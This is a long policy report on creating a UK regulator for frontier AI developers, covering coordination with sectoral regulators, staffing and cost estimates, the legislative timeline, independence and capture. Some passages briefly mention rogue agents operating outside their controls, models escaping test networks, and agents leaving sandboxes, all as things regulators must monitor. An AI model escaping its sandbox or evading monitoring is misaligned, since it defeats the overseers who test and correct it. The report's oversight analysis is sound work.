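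Westminster controls data protection, competition and most financial regulation across the UK, and it could probably legislate for AI developers across the UK too. Duties on hospitals, schools or councils to report faults would be harder to impose, because these services are devolved and, by convention, Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. Ministers could avoid some of this difficulty by putting the reporting duties on developers and suppliers.

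EU rules on medical devices still apply in Northern Ireland, so a repair that satisfied the rules in Great Britain might need further checks before a hospital in Belfast could use it. Northern Ireland also has its own regulators for workplace safety, equality and utilities. The gateways in an AI Act would have to include them. Otherwise, the regulator might be able to warn the HSE about a dangerous model but not the HSE's counterpart in Belfast.

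### Is the coordination worth it?

Companies could reasonably complain about double regulation. A developer that sold a health app might have to give the AI regulator and the MHRA similar evidence in different formats, then pay two fines for one mistake. Parliament could require sectoral regulators to ask the AI regulator for a document before demanding it from a developer, and forbid two penalties for the same breach. The competition rules already prevent a regulator from using its competition powers in a case that another has taken on, but they do not stop it from using its other powers.

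Coordination also takes time. Ofcom began a study of the cloud computing market in 2022 and referred it to the CMA for a full investigation in October 2023. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. In March 2026 it decided to open another investigation in May, into Microsoft's business software. By then Amazon and Microsoft had begun to make it cheaper to move data between suppliers. The handover was not the main reason the work took so long, but a process with this many stages would be too slow for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

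Blame-shifting is the more serious danger, as the collapse of Northern Rock showed. When customers queued to withdraw their savings from the bank in September 2007, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (the FCA's predecessor) shared responsibility for financial stability under a memorandum of understanding. MPs on the Treasury Committee later criticised the lack of clear leadership among them. An AI Act should therefore name the body that must act when a fault crosses sectors, rather than leave the choice to a memorandum.

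If each regulator examined the same model alone, developers would have to answer similar questions from the ICO, the FCA and the MHRA, each with only part of the evidence. Every regulator would also need its own specialists. The DRCF itself estimates that joint research on AI probably saved each of its four members £200,000, or £800,000 in total. That estimate covers research, not tests of models. Tests need scarcer skills and more computing power, so testing a model once and sharing the results could save more, provided that the sectoral regulators trusted the results enough not to repeat the tests.

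## What staff, equipment and money would it need?

Testing a model once on behalf of every regulator saves money only if skilled people do the testing. The new regulator and AISI would probably need around 200 staff between them to supervise about two dozen developers, and nearer 300 if the law also covered models that companies use only internally. The government could easily afford these staff, but recruiting them would be harder because the developers want to hire the same people.

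### The work and the people who do it

Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that a new model will not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. To test this claim, the regulator would need model evaluators to send the model hundreds of requests and record what it does. It would need a biologist to judge the answers, because how alarming an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it includes the only difficult step. It would also need security specialists to try to get round the filters and to check that the model cannot get out of the test network.

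If the regulator decides to delay the release, it needs lawyers to write an order that will survive an appeal, investigators to secure the evidence, and economists to estimate what the delay will cost the company and its customers. The economists would also help work out how large a fine needs to be.

Incident responders have to be available at any hour. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week. Someone who works 37 hours a week, for about 40 weeks a year after leave, illness and training, covers roughly a sixth of that, so each desk needs six people.

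The regulator could borrow some of this capacity. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That unit could help a hospital contain a rogue agent while the regulator dealt with the agent's developer.

### Clearances, rooms and computers

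Staff who test whether models can help people build weapons need access to government secrets. Applicants for Developed Vetting, the clearance for frequent access to top secret material, usually need to have lived in Britain for ten years, and the checks can take months. Many of the best AI specialists in London come from abroad and would not qualify. The regulator could keep a small cleared team for weapons testing and let other staff test for deception or loss of control, but the two groups could not discuss all their findings with each other.

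The regulator would also need secure rooms for reading developers' documents, and a test network with no route to the internet unless someone deliberately opens one. AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July 2026 shows why. Testing closed models on the developer's computers, under conditions the regulator sets, would be safer than keeping copies of them. A thief who broke into the regulator would then find test results but not the weights of several competing models.

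Computing power for tests is fairly cheap. The open-weight model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier examples takes up 400 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, so it fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, running that server all year costs about $140,000.

Retraining the model to see what it would do without its safeguards could cost even less. As in the hospital example, retraining on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations. A modern chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so retraining would take about 170 chip-hours and cost roughly $330. Training a frontier model from scratch would cost far more, but a regulator does not need to do that.

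British researchers and start-ups can already use public computing power for free through the AI Research Resource, according to the UK government's progress report on its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A regulator with two weeks to test a model could not queue behind them, so it would need a reserved share of that computing power or its own machines.

Closed models also cost money to run. The government has accepted up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That may suit a laboratory that looks for new diseases, but a regulator should pay for its own use of the models it tests.

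### What AISI has now

Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, but did not give its total headcount. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The top package was a civil service salary of £68,770 plus a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, so more than half of it was an exception to normal pay. A frontier developer in London may pay an experienced engineer more than twice as much, not counting shares.

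In the June 2025 Spending Review, the government allotted £2 billion to its AI plan, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If AISI's share covers the same years, it averages £60 million a year.

The Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, and Koopman's report on Budget day confirms the figure. The Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards but does not say how many years it covers. This is odd, because the same package gives a period for a much smaller item, £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

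The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by half, to £90 million, if it were spread over four years. It would raise the budget by two thirds if spread over three years, and triple it if spent in one. The government has not published the period, so nobody outside government can say how many permanent staff the money will support.

Larger totals in government announcements can also mislead. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The security items that Koopman lists, including £165 million for biosecurity, add up to £479 million, so this is probably the same money. AISI's share is about a quarter. In the same announcement, the Prime Minister's Office gave a figure of £200 million from "the last Spending Review", which is less than the £240 million that AISI alone was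 due to receive. The two figures must count different things, but the Prime Minister's Office did not explain the difference.

### What the sectoral regulators have

Sectoral regulators count their AI staff differently, so comparisons are rough. Ofcom put its AI experts at about 60 in 2024, but they work on everything from broadcasting to telecoms. Total headcount gives some idea of how many people each regulator could spare. The FCA has about 5,000 staff and could set up a team of 20 without much disruption. The same team would take up a tenth of the EHRC's staff of about 200.

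In February 2024 ministers offered regulators £10 million for research and practical tools, but they do not appear to have published a full account of what it bought. If a specialist costs £130,000 a year, including pension, tax and office space, £10 million would pay for about 77 specialists for one year, or 11 at each of the seven regulators described at the start. A temporary grant is better suited to buying a tool or a study than to building a team, because few good engineers will leave a permanent job for one that lasts a year.

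In May 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee called regulators' current funding "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" and asked the next government to agree further support with the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Their chair, Greg Clark, compared regulators' resources with the money available to major developers. Regulators will never match that money, so a better standard is whether they have enough people to do the tasks Parliament gives them.

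### How many people?

The estimate below covers the regulator and the testing that AISI would do for it. It rests on invented but plausible assumptions:

- The law covers 24 developers, and the regulator supervises eight of them closely.
- These eight release 20 major models a year between them.
- Each release takes 80 staff weeks to review. AISI spends 60 of these on testing and writing up, and the regulator spends 20 on the safety case and the decision.
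- If the law covers internal models, the eight developers also have 32 a year that need a review, at 40 staff weeks each. These reviews are shorter because many internal models are variants of one that staff already know.
- Each person works 40 weeks a year.

| Work | Basis | Staff, released models only | Staff, internal models too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing models | 1,600 staff weeks, or 2,880 with internal models | 40 | 72 |
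| Supervising developers | Five staff for each of the eight, plus four for the other 16; three more for each of the eight to check internal use and monitoring | 44 | 68 |
| Handling incidents | One desk day and night, plus five serious incidents at 48 staff weeks each, or ten with internal models | 12 | 18 |
| Designing new tests | A permanent team | 30 | 30 |
| Investigation and enforcement | Six staff per case; three cases at a time, or four with internal models | 18 | 24 |
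| Codes, economics and work with other regulators | A permanent team | 16 | 16 |
| Management, IT, security and recruitment | A quarter of the above | 40 | 57 |
| Total | | 200 | 285 |

Covering internal models therefore adds over 40% to the staff. The number of releases matters almost as much. The first total would rise to 250 if developers released 40 models a year instead of 20, or if each review took twice as long. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, so 200 for supervision alone would be generous by European standards.

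About 60 of the 200 staff would be testers and test designers at AISI. If AISI has close to 100 technical staff, that is more than half of them, and many now do research that the regulator would not have asked for. AISI would have to recruit or give up some of that research.

At £130,000 each, 200 staff would cost £26 million a year and 285 would cost £37 million. Adding £15 million for premises, computing and outside evaluators brings the totals to £41 million and £52 million. The extra £120 million for AISI would fund the 200-person regulator for almost three years.

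Starting up could cost more than this suggests. The National Audit Office estimated in 2023 that Ofcom would spend £169 million by March 2025 on preparing and introducing online safety regulation. Ofcom's regime covers perhaps 100,000 services, so a frontier regulator should need much less. But it would also have to pay staff for a year or two before it could enforce anything.

Staffing based on an annual average would also be too low in busy months. If five of the 20 releases came in the same four weeks, the reviews would need 100 people at once, but the estimate allows for only 40. Developers often release models close together because none wants to fall behind its competitors.

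### How much could AI do?

AI could reduce the work considerably when a computer can check the result, such as whether a model broke into a test network. Once the network is built, repeating the test can be cheap. If each run cost $150, a hundred runs would cost $15,000, about the same as employing one specialist for a month.

The main expense is designing the test. Specialists have to build a realistic network and secure it well enough that breaking in is a meaningful result. They also have to check the set-up, since a mistake can make a test far too easy or, as once happened at AISI, impossible to solve. Someone then has to work out what the result implies for a real company, whose staff would be trying to stop the attack.

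Government cyber teams have already had some success using AI for work that people can check. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code. A programmer can confirm that a flaw exists and that a repair works. The regulator could use the same tools to look for flaws in a developer's test software, or to search a million lines of agents' logs for signs that an agent had left its sandbox.

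Assessing a safety case is a different kind of task because there is no agreed correct answer to check the assessment against. Even METR and Anthropic, which both knew the models well, disagreed about whether the models had crossed a warning threshold. If an AI reviewer missed a serious weakness in a developer's argument, no program could detect the mistake.

The regulator could test an AI reviewer by planting flaws in old safety cases and counting how many it found. But a good score would show only that it could spot the kinds of flaw staff thought to plant, so it would be safer to use AI to suggest questions and leave the judgement to people. People make mistakes too, so at least two of them should read each safety case independently.

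AI would probably save a useful but modest amount of staff time. If it cut the testing of each release from 60 staff weeks to 40, the regulator and AISI would need about 12 fewer staff, including support staff, though they might well use the time saved for harder tests. They would also have to avoid using a developer's own model to assess that developer's evidence, or sending one company's secrets to a competitor's servers. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own machines would solve both problems, though it would be some months behind the best models.

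### Duties without staff

The Building Safety Regulator took on a legal duty before it had enough staff to carry it out. Parliament created it after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Since October 2023, companies in England have needed the regulator's approval before starting to build a residential block at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator was supposed to decide on applications for new buildings within 12 weeks.

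By 2025 these decisions were taking around nine months. That summer, roughly 150 applications for new buildings were waiting, covering more than 30,000 homes. The regulator, then part of the HSE, relied on fire services and council building inspectors to help assess each design, but these staff were scarce and had other work. It also complained that many applications lacked basic evidence, while builders said it had not explained clearly what it wanted.

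In June 2025 ministers announced new leadership, a fast-track process and more than 100 extra staff. The regulator set up its own team of specialists for new buildings and sent batches of applications to engineering firms. In January 2026 it left the HSE and became a separate body. Decisions became faster, but the regulator had needed these specialists just as much in 2023, and builders had already lost well over a year.

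An AI regulator could also fall behind, even with far fewer applications. Suppose it can review 15 models a year and developers submit 20. After a year, five models are waiting, which is four months' work. A four-month delay could matter more for a frontier model than for a block of flats, because the model may already have a successor by then.

If the law let a release go ahead once the regulator missed its deadline, a backlog would not hold developers up, but some models would reach the public without a proper review. Developers would also have a reason to launch risky models when the regulator was busiest.

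Parliament could reduce both dangers by starting with duties that need few staff, such as registration, record-keeping and incident reports. The duty to get a safety case approved would begin only after the regulator had hired its reviewers and completed several trial reviews on time. The regulator should also publish an example of an adequate safety case before that duty begins. A government that disliked the duty could postpone it indefinitely by denying the regulator staff, so the Act would need to set a latest start date.

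### Hiring and borrowing experts

Better pay would help, and Parliament could let the new regulator set its own pay outside the civil service scales, as the FCA does. AISI's allowances also show that the government can make exceptions. But even £200,000 would not match a developer's offer, and lawyers earning half as much as their engineering colleagues might reasonably resent the difference. The regulator would have to appeal to people who want to do public work or see inside several companies, and expect many to leave after two or three years.

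A secondment, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, avoids part of the pay problem because the employer can keep paying the salary. The regulator could borrow biologists from universities and security specialists from banks. The main weakness is how little time secondees have to do useful work. Someone who comes for a year, waits three months for clearance and takes two more to learn the job has seven months left. Secondees from developers would know most about frontier models, but the regulator could not give them access to cases involving their employer or its rivals.

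Regulators could also share a pool of experts, so that the MHRA and the FCA could each get help without employing a full team. This works well for planned studies, but in an emergency the regulators would all need the same people at once. If a model used in hospitals and banks were faulty, both the MHRA and the FCA would ask for help just when the AI regulator most needed its own testers. The pool would need an agreed order of priority and some spare staff, who are usually the first to be cut when budgets are tight.

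Grants can fund researchers who would never join the government. AISI has provided more than £15 million for outside research, and the UK government opened a £5 million fund for such research in March 2025, covering topics such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. Developers have also contributed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for AISI's Alignment Project. Grants can produce better tests for the regulator to use later, but a professor with a three-year grant cannot be expected to examine a new model at a few days' notice.

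Accredited outside evaluators are the best way to cope with a month in which five models are released. The regulator could agree terms with several firms in advance and pay for their time only when it needed them. But there are few such evaluators. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and the same coverage of all eight large developers would take 48. New firms would recruit from AISI, the universities and the developers, so at first accreditation would mostly move existing experts around rather than add new ones.

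## How would it be set up and kept independent of ministers and companies?

If ministers decided in January 2027 to create a regulator for frontier developers, it could probably issue its first binding orders in late 2029 and start judging safety cases in 2030. As of early December 2026, they had made no such decision. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was still considering every possible intervention. Constantin reported that by December Reynolds was arguing against a law.

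In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in cotton mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. For AI, Britain already has the experts, at AISI, but not the law, which is the reverse of its position with the early mills.

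### From decision to first order

The dates below are estimates for a government that wants the regulator and has a majority.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January to April 2027 | Ministers publish a plan and consult on it for 12 weeks |
| October 2027 | They introduce a bill |
| Early 2028 | The Commons backs the bill in principle; ministers choose a chair, and a shadow body starts recruiting |
| December 2028 | The bill becomes law |
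| Spring 2029 | Developers must register, keep records and report incidents |
| Late 2029 | The regulator gives its first improvement and stop orders |
| 2030 | Developers need an approved safety case before a major release |

Legislation can create the regulator in one sentence, but the provisions on its duties, its powers and who controls it are harder to draft. For example, Lord Clement-Jones's amendment proposing an Office for Cyber Resilience, published by the UK Parliament, began by stating that there is to be a "body corporate" of that name.

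A shadow body is a team that prepares for the regulator's work before the regulator has legal powers. It can hire people, start their security clearances, draft codes and rehearse reviews with developers that volunteer. Treasury rules restrict spending on a new public body before Parliament has approved it, so large-scale recruitment usually has to wait until the Commons has voted for the bill in principle. The team would also start inside a government department, and the chair would have to make sure its staff stopped seeking instructions from ministers once the regulator opened.

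Parliament can save more time by letting a consultation on draft codes count even if it took place before the bill became law. But developers and campaigners would then be commenting on codes for duties that MPs might still change.

The next general election must be held by August 2029, after the first duties start and before the first orders are made. A new government could stop the rest of the Act from taking effect by never signing the regulations that bring it into force. This is another reason to write the start dates into the Act. Ministers would then need a new law to delay a duty, even for a good reason such as a shortage of reviewers.

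### Two British precedents

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) opened in April 2011 as an agency of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), three weeks after the Fukushima disaster began. The HSE already had nuclear inspectors and the legal power to license sites, so the new agency could do its job from the first day. That autumn its chief inspector completed a review of what Britain should learn from Fukushima. Under the Energy Act 2013, the ONR left the HSE and became a separate legal entity in April 2014.

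The Online Safety Act started more slowly because Parliament had to create the duties as well as choose the regulator. The last row of the table is based on the earlier assumption that the leading developers release 20 major models a year.

| | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Agency opens, April 2011 | White paper, April 2019 |
| Bill introduced | November 2012 | March 2022 |
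| Bill becomes law | December 2013 | October 2023 |
| New arrangements begin | April 2014 | First duties, March 2025 |
| Total time | 3 years | 5 years and 11 months |
| Major AI models released in that time, at 20 a year | 60 | 118 |

Ofcom published its first draft codes two weeks after the Online Safety Act became law, but it needed another 13 months to consult on them and finish them. Companies then had three months to assess their risks. The duties to protect children did not begin until July 2025.

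Technology also changed while Parliament was considering the online safety bill. A Commons committee first went through it line by line in May and June 2022, and ChatGPT was released that November. This probably helps explain why the Act covers some chatbots and not others, the gap that hampered Ofcom over Grok.

The UK could build the institution first, as it did with the ONR, since AISI already has many of the testers. But the ONR's inspectors had statutory powers throughout those three years, and AISI has none.

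### What ministers could do in the meantime

The Tony Blair Institute expected in 2024 that a new regulator would take several years to set up. One option in its paper was to let ministers penalise developers in the meantime, using evidence from AISI. The paper warned against politicising enforcement but did not explain how to prevent this.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the cyber bill is more drastic. Sobel, a Labour MP who wants to ban superintelligent AI, proposed that regulations could let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Shutting down only the AI systems would be much safer, but neither power would stop a model running abroad.

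The most useful interim powers would be to demand information and to give short emergency orders. Ministers could have both on the day the bill became law, and AISI could advise on them. Fines are less suitable because they take months, and a minister negotiating with a company over investment could be tempted to drop a fine in exchange.

Interim powers should also have an end date. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week and set most of it to expire after two years, with a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. MPs could only accept or reject the powers as a whole. For AI, the ministerial powers could end when the regulator opened or after three years, whichever came first, unless both Houses voted to extend them. If recruitment delayed the regulator beyond three years and the vote failed, Britain would again have no powers over developers.

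The regulator should have a compulsory review after three years but no expiry date. Developers might try to wait out a body that was due to close, and few specialists would join it. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, that bill requires the minister to report on how the law is working. Someone outside government should review an AI law, because the review would need to consider whether ministers had interfered. An outside review would take longer, since the reviewer would have to learn the subject first.

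### Updating the rules

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with technology. The Tony Blair Institute wanted technical details kept out of the Act and cited the Automated Vehicles Bill as a good example. That bill became law in May 2024, but ministers did not plan to have the full system for self-driving vehicles running until the second half of 2027. Leaving details for later can help a bill pass sooner, but the rules may still take just as long to come into force.

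One sensible division would put the duties, powers and rights of appeal in the Act, the thresholds and the definition of an incident in regulations, and advice on test methods in the regulator's codes. Ministers could then change the compute threshold in a few months if a new training method made it useless. For urgent changes, Parliament sometimes lets regulations take effect immediately and lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days.

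The drawback is that Parliament loses control, as the Commons has not voted down a set of regulations since 1979. Ministers can also seek power over the scrutiny itself. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* to the cyber bill includes an amendment, again from Clement-Jones, that would stop ministers using regulations to change how Parliament examines codes of practice. It followed a recommendation from the Lords committee on delegated powers. An AI Act could let ministers change the thresholds but not the procedure for doing so.

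### Choosing and removing the board

Ministers normally choose the chair of a British regulator after an open competition. A Commons committee may question their preferred candidate but usually cannot block the appointment. In 2025 Lisa Nandy chose David Kogan to chair the new football regulator. At his hearing he disclosed to MPs that he had donated to her 2020 campaign for the Labour leadership. The commissioner for public appointments later found that she had broken the rules by not declaring the donation, but Kogan kept the job.

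Removing a chair can matter even more. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, less than halfway through his five-year term because they wanted the CMA to do more for growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business, and the CMA was then investigating Amazon's position in cloud computing. An independent panel, rather than the chair, ran that case and found against Amazon that July. An AI regulator could protect its decisions by having a similar panel decide on long stop orders and large fines. Urgent orders would still need a single official who could act within hours.

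Parliament has given much stronger protection to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Since 2011 the Chancellor has needed the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its head. The same rule would make it hard for ministers to replace an AI regulator's chair for delaying an American company's model. But appointments would take longer, and a new government with a mandate to change AI policy might have to work with a chair who opposed it. A single six-year term would limit that problem and mean the chair never had to seek reappointment, but the regulator would lose an experienced leader at the end of each term.

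### Instructions from ministers

Ministers may give the Office for Nuclear Regulation general directions about its work, but they may not tell it how to use its regulatory powers in a particular case, except on national security grounds. An AI regulator could follow the same rule. Ministers could then ask it to give priority to models used in hospitals, but could not tell it to approve Gemini.

Such a rule would also help ministers under pressure from another government. If the White House asked for the release of a delayed model, the prime minister could truthfully reply that the law left the decision to someone else. But the US could respond with tariffs on British cars, which would harm carmakers because of a decision that no elected politician had made.

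The national security exception needs a limit, because the government is already seeking broad powers of this kind over technology suppliers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes changes to the cyber bill published in August. Ministers could order companies in energy, health and other critical sectors to stop using a supplier. They would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but not the supplier, and could forbid the company to discuss it. The telecoms law that ministers used against Huawei requires more openness. Secrecy may be necessary to protect an intelligence source, but a minister could also use it to hide a weak case.

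### A duty to promote growth?

Parliament could leave economic growth out of the regulator's duties, require the regulator to take it into account, as Ofcom must in much of its work, or make it a secondary objective. Since 2023, the FCA has had a secondary objective that requires it to help the economy grow and compete internationally, but only as far as this is compatible with its main objectives, such as protecting consumers.

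If the regulator had a general growth duty, as Ofcom does, developers could cite it against any stop order. The duty would also duplicate the work of the AI Taskforce and the business department. But leaving growth out entirely could make officials careless about the cost of delay. A narrower duty would be enough, requiring the regulator to estimate what each order would cost the developer and its customers before issuing it, and to explain why nothing cheaper would work. This would take staff a day or two, and in an emergency they could do it after issuing the order.

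### Secret evidence and Parliament

Commons committees can question a regulator in public. On 13 October 2026, MPs heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials, in the order recorded in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This was a good way to compare their accounts. But these committees do not normally see secret intelligence, so MPs could not check whether a model had helped testers to design a weapon.

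The Intelligence and Security Committee could oversee the secret work of AISI and the regulator. Its nine MPs and peers examine the work of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in private, and the prime minister can keep sensitive material out of its published reports. The law does not name AISI among the bodies the committee oversees, and the committee has complained for years that ministers place security work in departments outside its remit. An AI Act could add both bodies' secret work to that remit and require ministers to tell the committee about every secret direction within, say, a week.

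However, members could not tell other MPs what they had learned, and few would understand the tests. Parliament could also appoint an independent reviewer with security clearance and technical advisers. Britain already has one for terrorism law, a senior lawyer who sees secret material and publishes reports that ministers must put before Parliament. But an AI reviewer would take up the time of cleared specialists the regulator needed for its tests.

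### Who pays?

The ONR recovers well over 90% of its costs from the nuclear industry, mostly by charging companies for its inspectors' work. Ofcom also charges the companies it regulates. Its online safety fees apply to providers with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue from the services covered, unless they earn less than £10 million in Britain. Before it could charge these fees, Ofcom paid for its preparations with money from radio spectrum licences, and it is now recovering that money from the online companies. Taxpayers could similarly lend an AI regulator the money to start up.

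A levy on AI developers would be affordable. If the eight closely supervised developers paid 90% of the estimated £41 million a year and the other 16 paid the rest, each of the eight would pay about £4.6 million, roughly eight minutes of Alphabet's revenue, and each of the others about £260,000.

The levy would protect the regulator from Treasury cuts, but it could also make it dependent on its largest payers. If one of the eight left Britain, the regulator would lose 11% of its income, so its managers would have a financial reason to avoid driving a developer away. The Treasury should make up any shortfall until the regulator could recalculate the levy. Parliament should approve the total budget for several years at a time, so that neither ministers nor developers could threaten the regulator's funding after a decision they disliked. MPs would have less control over its spending from year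 to year.

Charging by the hour, as the ONR does, is fairer to companies that cause little work. But it gives a developer a reason to object to every extra question, so a fixed levy would suit routine supervision better. The regulator could charge separately for expensive extra work, such as repeating a test because the developer supplied the wrong version of its model.

### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. This can happen without bribery if officials rely on the companies for information, hope to work for them, or spend so much time with their staff that they adopt their assumptions.

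In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI policy, according to a summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law. The committee feared that a few companies could take control of the market. It also thought the government was focusing too narrowly on AI safety and that fears of human extinction were exaggerated, although it wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. Rules written with the leading developers' help could favour those developers and keep out smaller rivals. The committee recommended that officials check how their proposals would affect competition, invite outside critics to challenge them, and publish proposed technical standards for comment. Each of these steps would add weeks to writing a new code.

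Several later events make the warning look justified. In February 2025 the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, on the same day it renamed AISI. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she said he had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

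Companies also help shape proposals for regulating them. Contributors to the Tony Blair Institute's paper included a co-founder of Anthropic and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta, though the paper notes that they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The paper argued that AISI should not become a regulator and that Britain probably did not need a new one soon. Researchers with no ties to the industry have reached similar conclusions, so the contributor list does not discredit the advice.

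This is evidence of close relationships and influence on policy. It doesn't show that a company has bought a favourable safety judgement, and Britain has no frontier regulator to capture yet. But ministers would choose the regulator's first board and approve its first budget while those relationships continued.

### Staff who come from developers, or leave for them

Banning people who have worked for developers would exclude much of the available expertise. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would be more practical to make recruits sell their shares and keep them off cases about a former employer for two years. But in a team of five supervising one company, the person who knew its systems best would often have to step aside.

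People who leave are a harder problem, because an inspector who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it long before applying. The regulator could bar departing staff for six months from joining any company they had supervised, and pay them during that time. If 15 people a year left for developers and each earned £100,000, this would cost £750,000 a year, less than 2% of the budget. Some good candidates would refuse to accept the restriction, especially those who wanted only a short spell in government. Board members and senior managers could face a longer ban, since they make more of the decisions and the regulator needs fewer of them.

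### Depending on developers for access

Developers can refuse to show AISI their next model, so outsiders cannot be sure that AISI never softens a finding to stay on good terms with developers. A statutory right of access would remove most of this pressure from the regulator, but its staff would still need a developer's engineers to explain how a system worked.

The regulator could reduce that dependence by regularly checking developers' claims against other sources, such as whistleblowers, cloud companies' records and tests by a second evaluator. It could also publish a yearly count of the requests each developer refused or answered late. A company embarrassed by its figures might then do only what the law required, and the regulator would lose some of the informal help that makes testing quicker.
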